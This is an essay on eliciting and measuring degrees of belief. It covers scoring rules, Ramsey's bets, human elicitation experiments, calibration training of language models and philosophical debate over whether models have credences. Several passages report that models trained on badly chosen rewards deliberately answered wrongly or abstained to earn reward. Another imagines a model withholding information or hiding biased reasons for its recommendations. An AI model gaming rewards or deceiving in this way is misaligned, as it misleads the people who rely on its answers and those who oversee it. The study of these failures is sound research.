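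McCarthy's paper also described the general form of proper rules for any finite number of outcomes, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Leonard Savage, author of the 1954 theory of choice, made such rules a foundation for subjective probability in a 1971 paper. The modern standard reference is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), which appeared in a journal in 2007. They call a rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the best expected score.

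### One report, every bet

Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains probably has a degree of belief in rain of at least 0.6, but we can't learn the exact number from this one bet. A scored report gives us the exact number because, as the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989, it is equivalent to a large collection of bets.

Levinstein explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. With a degree of belief x in rain, she expects to lose 2 − x by taking the umbrella and 4x by leaving it, so she should take it if x is above 0.4. She should therefore take it whether her belief is 0.5 or 0.95. But she may later have to decide whether to cancel a picnic or buy baseball tickets, and each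 decision has its own cutoff. The further her belief is from the truth, the more of these decisions she is likely to get wrong.

We can turn this into a score by letting a computer bet for the forecaster. A ticket pays $2 if it rains, and the computer draws its price at random between $0 and $2. The computer buys the ticket if the price is less than $2 times the forecaster's report. Suppose the forecaster believes in rain to degree 0.7, so the ticket is worth $1.40 to them, but reports 0.9. The price has a one-in-five chance of falling between $1.40 and $1.80, in which case the computer overpays by 20 cents on average. The exaggeration therefore costs the forecaster an expected 4 cents. In the table above, the expected Brier penalty is also 0.04 higher for a report of 0.9 than for a report of 0.7. The two amounts match exactly for every report because the Brier score gives equal weight to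 bets at every price.

Other proper scores give some prices more weight than others. If t is the cutoff of a bet, as a share of its prize, and m(t) is the weight on bets with that cutoff, the penalties for a report of x are

if true: ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, from x to 1

if false: ∫ t m(t) dt, from 0 to x

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. A weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. If all the weight is on one cutoff, as with Alice's umbrella, every report on the correct side of the cutoff gets the same expected score.

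Levinstein argues that the right score for a forecast depends on the decisions people expect to base on it. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a fire matters a great deal to someone buying fire insurance, so something like the logarithmic score suits them. But they would act the same way whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, and the logarithmic score still distinguishes between these. If an AI company orders stricter safeguards whenever the chance of crossing a danger threshold exceeds 10%, it should choose a score that gives plenty of weight to accuracy around 10%. Its safety researcher's estimate of 80% could be some way off without changing the decision.

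The theorem makes scoring look like an efficient version of Ramsey's method, in which one answer replaces a long series of choices. Scoring also keeps Ramsey's main assumption, since Levinstein assumes that Alice is coherent and maximises expected utility. Some philosophers would rather value accuracy for its own sake, without mentioning bets. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) points out that their measures of accuracy have the same mathematics as the scoring rules used for elicitation. Levinstein objects that nothing in the idea of accuracy seems to rule out the linear score. We can explain what is wrong with that score by comparing the bets someone would make with a belief of 0.7 and with a belief of 1.

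### Why a cautious person shades the report

The proofs above assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. If the score determines a payment in dollars, this assumption requires them to value every dollar equally. Section 2 described someone with no other money who values sums by their square roots. Suppose this person believes a claim to degree 0.8 and will receive $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty.

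| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | 9.04 |
| 0.74 | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | 9.07 |
| 0.50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.66 |

The honest report has the highest expected payment, but a report of about 0.74 has the highest expected utility. By lowering the report, this person gives up $2.76 if the claim is true and gains $9.24 if it is false, and a dollar is worth more to them in the second case, where they would otherwise have only $36. They choose the lower report even though they understand the rule perfectly. An observer who took the report at face value would underestimate the belief, but by less than with the simple sale in section 2, which gave 0.64.

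The reverse happens below one half, where a belief of 0.2 would become a report of about 0.26. Cautious people therefore seem less sure than they are, whether they think the event likely or unlikely. Someone with a stake in the event has a further reason to misreport, because the payment can serve as insurance.

Lowering the stakes has the same drawback here as with Ramsey's bets. If the highest payment is $1, a report that is wrong by 0.1 lowers the expected payment by one cent. An experimenter could instead measure how each person values money and correct the reports, but this requires more measurements and assumptions. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between the theoretical literature, which stresses that its procedures need strong auxiliary assumptions, and the equally large empirical literature.

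### Paying in chances of a prize

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by paying in lottery tickets. If the only outcomes are winning a fixed prize, say $8, and winning nothing, an expected-utility maximiser wants the greatest chance of winning, however they feel about risk.

One family of methods goes back to Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who in 1964 described how to find the lowest price at which someone would sell an object. The seller names a price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than the named price, they sell the object for the full offer. If it is lower, they keep the object. Naming a false price cannot improve the offer, and can only make the seller miss a sale they would have wanted or sell for too little.

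In 2009 the economist Edi Karni proposed mechanisms that replace the price with a probability. Suppose someone holds a ticket that wins the prize if it rains, and states a probability q of rain. The experimenter draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is greater than q, the person exchanges the ticket for a lottery that wins with probability r, and otherwise they keep it. Someone with a belief of 0.7 who says 0.9 will keep the ticket when r is 0.8, and so give up a better chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is

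pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is highest when q equals p. A misreport lowers it by (q − p)²/2, or half the cost in the Brier score. Like Ramsey, Karni compares a gamble on the event in question with one whose chances the person already accepts. His mechanisms do not even require people to maximise expected utility, as *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* notes.

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published the binarized scoring rule in 2013. It turns the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize. A report of q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, so a report of 0.8 gives a 96% chance of the prize if the claim is true and a 36% chance if it is false. These are the same figures as in the payment table, but our cautious person no longer has a reason to lower the report. The rule soon became economists' preferred method.

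To see whether it works in practice, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked students at the University of Pittsburgh to report a probability they had just been told. For example, students learned that a red urn had an 80% chance of being selected over a blue one, and then had to state how likely the red urn was. They did this for ten pairs of urns, with chances of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The researchers told every student that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8, and also showed one group exactly how each possible answer would change that chance.

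The students who saw the details gave the wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. Only 15% of the first group gave the right number every time, against 50% of the second. The first group's errors tended towards 50%. When the right answer was not 50%, 28.3% of their reports were too close to it, compared with 5.8% in the other group.

Danz and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict these errors, so dislike of risk does not explain them. The more likely cause is how the choice looks. A student who lowers the report from 0.8 to 0.7 gives up 5 percentage points of winning chance if the urn is red, and gains 15 if it is blue. To see that this is a bad exchange, the student has to weight the two figures by how likely each urn is, and even then the overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%.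 One student explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

Danz and colleagues gave a third group a calculator that did the weighting, but people in this group still made errors 32.5% of the time. A fourth group began without the details but, after each round, saw the chance of winning they had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. People seem to have learned the incentives and then responded to them wrongly. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found a similar effect with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. People made more false reports after seeing the incentives, though they spent just as long on the task.

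Repeating a number printed on the screen is an unusual task, and most beliefs take some work to form. Danz and colleagues therefore also asked the students for a new estimate after they had seen balls drawn from the urn. In the group with full details, 33% of these estimates were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups. The effect was in the same direction as before, but smaller. Showing participants the details of the incentives can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see these details, but the difference disappeared when they did.

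In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. Scoring can still be useful. The 2022 paper cites earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and paying people did better than not paying them. For human forecasters, it is probably sensible to use a proper rule, tell people truthfully that honesty is their best policy, and provide the formula only on request. Of the 60 students who did not see the details, one asked for them. But this approach relies on people's trust, which a proper rule was meant to make unnecessary.

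### Scores as training signals

A developer can adjust a language model's internal settings until its outputs get better scores. The result doesn't depend on whether the model understands the scoring rule or wants a prize, so the developer doesn't have to persuade it that honesty is in its interest.

Almost every language model is first trained with a proper scoring rule. The penalty is Good's score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Because this score is proper, such training tends to make token probabilities match frequencies in the training text.

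But training scores the model's predictions of text. Suppose that in the training text, "the capital of Australia is" comes before "Canberra" seven times in ten and before "Sydney" three times in ten. The model gets the best expected score by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. That is a well-calibrated forecast of what people write, but it would be a poor degree of belief that Sydney is the capital. A model could contain excellent information about the capital and still give "Sydney" 0.3, because its score depends on how well it predicts the text.

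Developers then often train models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's settings to make high-reward attempts at problems more likely. In mathematics and other subjects where answers can be checked, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule for confidence, and predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

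Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

Because of the second term, the model does best by stating q = p. Its score is then p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

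The reward for correctness is necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. Under the logarithmic score, an honest report of 60% has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer, which scores 0, would still be better.

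Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

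| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task it was trained for, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost about one point of accuracy. Part of the improvement carried over to the new tasks, where training with the usual reward had made calibration worse. The average gap there was still large, at 21 points, so anyone using such a model on an unfamiliar task would have to check its percentages again. Discrimination carried over better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new tasks, compared with 0.50, or chance, for the model trained with the usual reward.

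On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the trained confidences, but an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that a model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer down, the words have a probability near 1 whether or not they are true.

### What a badly chosen score teaches

The most informative follow-up to this method in 2026 is *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues. They worked out which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly, then trained models on both good and bad rewards. Their general reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. They set three conditions. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong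 one. Stating confidence honestly must give the highest expected reward. And an honest model's expected reward must rise with the probability that its answer is right.

They also show how to construct such rewards from a quiz. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above t. For example, with t = 0.8 a wrong answer loses 4 points, so someone who is right four times in five breaks even. Tan and colleagues imagine asking the same question at every possible threshold, with the model's stated confidence determining whether it answers or abstains each time. A weighted total over all the thresholds meets their conditions, at least in a weak form. This is Schervish's collection of bets again, with abstention in place of a refused bet. If the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − t) and the stated confidence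 is c, the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

When Tan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions, and it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward was 1 for a right answer minus twice the Brier penalty, the model gave up selectively. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the usual reward. This agrees with the theory, in which failing deliberately earns a higher reward on average whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

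Rewards that met the conditions mostly left accuracy unchanged. One exception was a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which passes all the theoretical tests. On the easiest group in a set of advanced mathematics problems, accuracy was 33% with this reward and 53% with the usual one. A proof that a behaviour earns the highest reward does not guarantee that training will find it.

Tan and colleagues also compared several proper rules that differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. An honest report is best under all of them, but the trained models tended to err in the direction their rule penalised less. This pattern appeared in three small models from two developers. Other researchers have changed what the score applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to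 reason about a range of possible answers.

### A disclosed belief or a skill

An experimenter who scores a person's reports assumes that the person already has a degree of belief and that the score gives them a reason to disclose it. Training instead changes a model until its numbers score well, and compares those numbers only with whether the answers were right. A model could score perfectly by reporting an estimate it already had, or by learning from scratch which kinds of answers tend to be wrong.

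A comparison in Damani and colleagues' paper suggests that much of the improvement can come from learning of the second kind. They took the questions and answers of a model trained with the usual reward, and trained a separate model to predict which answers were right. This second model could not report the first one's beliefs, because it had access only to what the first had written. Yet its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the new tasks, not much worse than the 0.03 and 0.21 of the model that stated its own confidence. So good calibration is weak evidence that a model is reporting a belief of its own.

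The evidence from discrimination is more favourable to disclosure. On the new tasks, the separate model had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model trained to state its confidence may be able to use the internal representations with which it produced the answer, which would be something like access to its own state. But the models also differed in other ways, since only one wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

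The written analysis of uncertainty seems to contribute less than the training. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model with the usual reward to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The leanings that Tan and colleagues found also count against simple disclosure. Someone who had a fixed degree of belief and reported it honestly would give the same number under every strictly proper rule, but the models' numbers depended partly on the rule. This evidence is not decisive, because a separate model was trained under each rule, and training may have changed whatever beliefs the model had as well as its reports. Still, we cannot infer from a rule's propriety alone that a trained number is the model's real degree of belief.

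Calling the result a skill does not rule out belief, either. A weather forecaster who has received a score every day for twenty years has also learned which skies tend to bring rain. We would normally say that this training improved the forecaster's beliefs, which fits Ramsey's standard for habits. We say so because the forecaster also uses the estimate in other ways, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question from their model and gave each a vote in proportion to its stated confidence. The winning answer was right more often than under a simple majority vote. But the researchers, rather than the model, acted on the stated confidence, and the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

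## The view that neither the report nor the bet is the belief

Reporting confidence that scores well may be a learned skill, and a bet depends on what the bettor wants as well as on what they believe. Some philosophers conclude that a degree of belief is an inner state distinct from any report or bet, however carefully an experimenter obtains them. One could also draw the weaker conclusion that reports and bets need better design.

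### A believer who never bets

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued that the main attempts to explain degrees of belief through choice all fail. De Finetti had reduced degrees of belief to betting behaviour, Jeffrey had used bets to measure them, and Ramsey and later writers had analysed them through preferences in general. Eriksson and Hájek proposed treating degree of belief as a primitive concept, whose meaning comes from its place in a theory of rational belief and decision rather than from a definition in other terms.

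One of their cases is a Zen monk who has given up all preferences. He does not care whether he gets wet or whether he wins a bet, so no offer can reveal what he thinks. But he can still look at a dark sky and think that it will probably rain. If degrees of belief were patterns in preferences, he would have no degrees of belief.

A follower of Ramsey can reply that belief is a matter of what someone would do if the occasion arose, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. The monk, who has no desires, would take an umbrella if he cared about staying dry. But a monk who cared would have a different mind, and giving him desires might change his opinions too. It is also natural to say that he would take the umbrella because he already thinks it will rain. Arsenic's chemistry explains why it kills, and on the inner-state view a belief explains behaviour in the same way.

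The case also illustrates the difference between measuring a thing and defining it. A thermometer measures temperature by the height of the liquid in its tube, but that height is not the temperature, so a cracked thermometer can give a wrong reading. Likewise, the ticket owner in section 2 who would sell for $64 has a belief of 0.8, which the price measures incorrectly. Ramsey, who himself had doubts about money bets, could agree and add that the owner's full set of preferences measures it correctly. The monk is a problem for that answer too, because he has no preferences.

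No actual person is quite like the monk, but a language model might be. If preferences define belief, a model without preferences has no beliefs, however well it answers questions about chemistry. If preferences only help us measure belief, the model may have beliefs that we must find by other means. Calling belief primitive does not tell us what those means are, which is a serious drawback when we are asking whether a new kind of thing has beliefs at all.

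### Different beliefs, same choices

Even for people who do have preferences, more than one combination of beliefs and values can fit the same choices. Suppose two safety researchers can buy a ticket for q dollars that pays $1 if the next model crosses the danger threshold. Anna believes to degree 0.8 that it will, and values a dollar equally either way. Her expected gain is

0.8(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.8 − q

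Ben's degree of belief is only 0.5, but he expects to lose his job if the model crosses the threshold, so a dollar would then be worth four times as much to him. His expected gain is

0.5 × 4(1 − q) − 0.5q = 2 − 2.5q

This is 2.5 times Anna's figure at every price. Both will buy below 80 cents and refuse above it, so nobody can tell from these bets which of them is more worried about the model.

Ramsey's full method can separate them, because it also has each researcher compare a dollar after good news with a dollar after bad news. But the options are imaginary, and the answers are only as accurate as the researchers' insight into their own preferences.

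Even a complete list of a person's preferences leaves a further ambiguity, because Ramsey assumed that people weight each outcome by their degree of belief in it. His method gave Maya a belief of 0.75 that the bridge would reopen and 0.25 that it would not. If her beliefs were instead the squares of these, about 0.56 and 0.06, and she weighted outcomes by the square roots of her beliefs, she would make exactly the same choices, although her beliefs would add up to much less than 1. Ramsey's description is simpler, which is a good reason for an observer to use it, but someone who thinks there is a fact about what goes on in Maya's head will want a further reason to accept it.

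### What researchers attribute to a model

In decision theory, mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that, together with utilities, cause and explain what an agent does, while behaviourists treat credences as a formal device for summarising the agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a language model's confidence generally use the term literally and in the mentalist sense.

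They support this by ruling out other readings of "confidence". The word could be shorthand for token probabilities, but those concern which word comes next, while researchers attribute to models confidence about films and chemistry. It could also mean only a useful number extracted from the model. Keeling and Street reply that this does not fit researchers' stated aim, which is often to make models honest about their own uncertainty. Researchers with that aim have to distinguish the model's confidence from a number that merely looks right.

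They argue that the behaviourist reading also fits badly, because a behaviourist would collect consistent choices as evidence, while researchers have mostly collected reports and repeated answers. That description was fair in 2024 but is less so now that studies such as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infer a model's degree of belief from its decisions as well as its reports.

If attributions of credences to a model are taken literally, they may be true or false. A model can have credences in the human sense only if different materials can realise them, so that a computer can have them as well as a brain. Keeling and Street note that one can accept this about credences without accepting it about feelings.

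They don't treat a model's own reports as evidence that it has credences, since a system trained to imitate human writing would produce such reports whether or not it had credences. They think it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model that moves through a simulated building by text commands and then describes the layout may well have internal states that represent how likely each room is to be where the model places it. But the model might also do this by using statistical patterns in language, so they think the argument needs more support.

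Evidence from inside the models helps somewhat. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model must contain information about truth. Keeling and Street call this evidence inconclusive for two reasons. The information need not be a belief, because a probe could predict just as well from a desire whose strength happened to follow the truth. It also need not be a *degree* of belief, which requires the model to attach something like a number to each proposition.

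### Three instruments that may miss

Even if models have credences, the usual techniques might not detect them. Since chance affects which figure a model writes, Keeling and Street infer that no single report can directly measure its credence. If the model answers 100 times and nearly all the answers lie between 93% and 97%, an estimate of about 95% is more reasonable, and they think the same is probably true of people. But using repeated answers to deal with chance introduces problems with the spread of those answers.

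The temperature setting, written T, divides the score that the model gives each token before the model converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of token k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ e^(x_i / T)

where x_k is the score of token k and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two answers are possible and one scores 1 point more than the other. The model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, although nothing inside the model has changed except this last calculation.

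Other settings remove unlikely answers. In the *Fight Club* example, restricting the model to the two most likely names, Fincher and Coppola (top-k sampling with k = 2), raises Fincher's share from 40% to 40/75, or 53%. If the user restricts it to the smallest group of names whose combined probability exceeds 30% (top-p sampling with p = 0.3), the group contains only Fincher, so the model names him every time. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off distorts least, since it reproduces the probabilities the model learned.

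To get from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition, a researcher needs a rule that connects the two. Keeling and Street try several. Suppose a model, asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives these probabilities to its next word:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.45 |
| Absolutely | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.20 |
| No | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.05 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.45, as the credence. But "Absolutely" means the same thing here, so a better rule adds the two probabilities and gets 0.60. The same rule gives a credence of 0.15 that Fincher did not direct the film. The two credences add up to 0.75, and dividing by that total gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. But this rule ignores "Probably", which expresses partial belief, and nobody knows how to combine a 20% chance of writing "Probably" with a 45% chance of writing "Yes".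 The same output has now given three different credences, and rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may change all of them.

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by allowing only the answers A and B, but wording still has an effect. The three techniques also share a source of error, because reports and repeated answers are both sampled from the token probabilities. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent instruments.

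These objections are strongest against equating a credence with any single report or bet. Reports and bets may still carry information, just as a bathroom scale with a random error of a kilogram is still useful to someone who weighs themselves often. The comparison is limited because we can test a scale with a known weight, but we have no language model with a known credence on which to test reports and bets.

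### The interpretationist reply

Interpretationists deny that belief is something further that reports and bets could fail to measure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes, without endorsing, a 2025 summary of the view by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a version in terms of explanation, and stress that on this version very simple creatures can have beliefs and belief does not require consciousness.

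The idea comes from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by supposing it has beliefs and desires "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the view to language agents, programs that use a language model to choose what a simulated character does. One such character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If we can best predict what it says and does by supposing that it wants to hold the party and has beliefs about how to do so, then on this view it has that desire and those beliefs.

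This view is close to Ramsey's, except that speech counts as behaviour. An interpretationist can therefore credit the monk with beliefs, since supposing that he expects rain helps us predict what he will say about the weather. The view is less helpful with Anna and Ben if we know only their bets. When two combinations of belief and value predict equally well, an interpretationist has to look for more behaviour or accept that there is no fact about which is right.

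Another worry is that we can sometimes predict what people do by attributing beliefs they don't hold. For example, we can predict an actor's lines by supposing that he believes what Hamlet believes. The interpretationist will reply that this supposition fails to predict what the actor does outside the theatre. That is a good answer for actors, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which may take on a different character in each conversation and has no obvious behaviour outside those characters.

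*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests the predictive claim experimentally, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Some philosophers therefore want evidence from both a model's internal states and its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations and dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a popular strategy of searching inside models for states that constitute beliefs, and holds that such work needs behavioural evidence as well.

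### The engineer's reply and the imitator

An engineer may not care how this argument is resolved. If a model's answers are right 80% of the time when it writes "80%", a user can decide how much to rely on them without knowing what produced the figure. Although Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) are looking for beliefs, they partly agree in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accepting that reliable estimates of uncertainty can sometimes be enough for trusting a system without examining its internals.

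The worry about imitation mentioned in section 1 comes from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Suppose a calibrated chemistry student gets 90% of questions about naming compounds right, and 50% of questions about reaction rates. A model that imitates this student will write "90%" and "50%". If the model is exactly as good at chemistry as the student, it will be perfectly calibrated, even though its figures describe the student's accuracy. If the developer then improves the model until it gets 95% of the reaction-rate questions right, it will still write "50%" for those questions as long as it is imitating the student.

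Lin and colleagues considered this possibility when they trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to mathematical problems. Its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on problems of a different kind from those in training. They also found evidence that this depended on representations the model already had, which correlated with the uncertainty of its answers. They concluded that the model was sensitive to its own uncertainty and was not copying human examples. This is good evidence against pure imitation in one specially trained model, but it is little evidence about a chatbot that writes "80%" without such training.

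The difference hardly matters to a user with a thousand chemistry problems and an answer key, who can judge from the record how far to trust the figures and should check them again after each update. The difference matters more when the questions change and nobody can check the answers, because an imitator's figures will follow those of the person it imitates rather than its own rate of error.

The distinction between report and belief also matters when a model might have better information than it reports. The weather presenter who reads out a 30% chance of rain gives viewers a calibrated figure, but anyone who could see the umbrella would get a better forecast for that day. A model could withhold information in the same way, and people could not detect this from a good average record. Herrmann and Levinstein say that one reason to measure belief is to detect deception. They also imagine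 a model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for recommendations it actually bases on race or gender.

The engineer's reply is least useful for one-off forecasts, such as the safety researcher's 80%, because they have no track record. A manager who relies on such a figure needs another reason to think that it expresses the researcher's judgement and that the judgement is sound.

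### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models. We can promise a model money for a good forecast, but it cannot receive the money and might not want it. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reconstruct beliefs from, because models produced only text and did not plan far ahead. This second objection has weakened since 2024, as models now carry out long tasks as agents. Researchers can also read and change every internal state of a model and reset it between questions, which they cannot do with people.

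They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth. They set four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

By the accuracy criterion, the representation should mostly be right where we expect the model to know the answer. If it is graded, it should do well under a proper scoring rule. Davidson similarly advised interpreters of a foreign speaker to begin by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs about obvious things are true. But accuracy alone is a weak test. One group of researchers built probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein found that these sentences never contained "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed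 that the probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

**Coherence.** The representation should roughly obey the laws of probability, and it should not change when a sentence is reworded. A researcher can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 90% confident that it is even should not be 90% confident that it is odd. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe that had picked up a different property, such as "most Westerners believe this", could look coherent on many sets of sentences.

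**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This standard is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could represent truth differently for each subject. It also matters a great deal in practice, because researchers can only test a probe on settled questions but most want to measure models' beliefs about unsettled ones, such as whether AI will surpass human intelligence within ten years. Without uniformity, success with city names gives no reason to trust the probe on that question. Herrmann and Levinstein cite mildly discouraging evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that truth seemed to have a different internal direction in positive and negative statements about cities.

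To meet the condition of use, a model should rely on the representation when producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind, altering the supposed truth representation and checking how well the model still judged statements true or false. More complex cases are harder to interpret, because accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

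Use is the standard closest to Ramsey's view, since he also tied belief to action. But here the experimenter changes the supposed belief and watches the behaviour, whereas Ramsey worked back from behaviour to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation meets the standards, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. An interpretationist would disagree if attributing beliefs to the model still helped predict its behaviour.

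### The questions of fact

Experiments cannot settle the whole dispute, since an interpretationist and a mentalist could agree on every result and still disagree about what a belief is. But the case for each view also depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

- Does a model act on the confidence it reports, for instance by declining to answer when the figure is low? If not, its reports may still be useful forecasts, but they are not what Ramsey meant by degrees of belief.
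- Do a model's reports, bets and other decisions all fit a single number? If they do, mentalists have something definite to explain, and interpretationists have most of what they ask for.
- Do its probabilities obey the laws of probability, and do they stay the same when the question is reworded?
- Does it have preferences stable enough for a bet to work on? If it has none, Ramsey's method cannot measure its beliefs, though it might have beliefs as the monk does.
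- Does some internal state carry its confidence, so that changing the state changes both what the model reports and what it does?
- How far do pay, loyalty and fear of the consequences separate the probabilities that an AI company's staff report from those they would act on?

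## Whether models act on the confidence they report

Ramsey measured a belief by how far someone would act on it. A language model answering questions can act on its confidence by declining to answer. Researchers call this abstention and have studied it more than any other way a model might use its confidence. If a model reports 60% confidence and still answers when the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a right answer, it does not seem to be acting on the confidence it reported.

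### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a degree of belief p in its answer expects to earn, by answering,

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

This is at least zero, so answering is at least as good as abstaining, when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. For a model that is 80% confident, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so it should answer. The threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 99% for 100.

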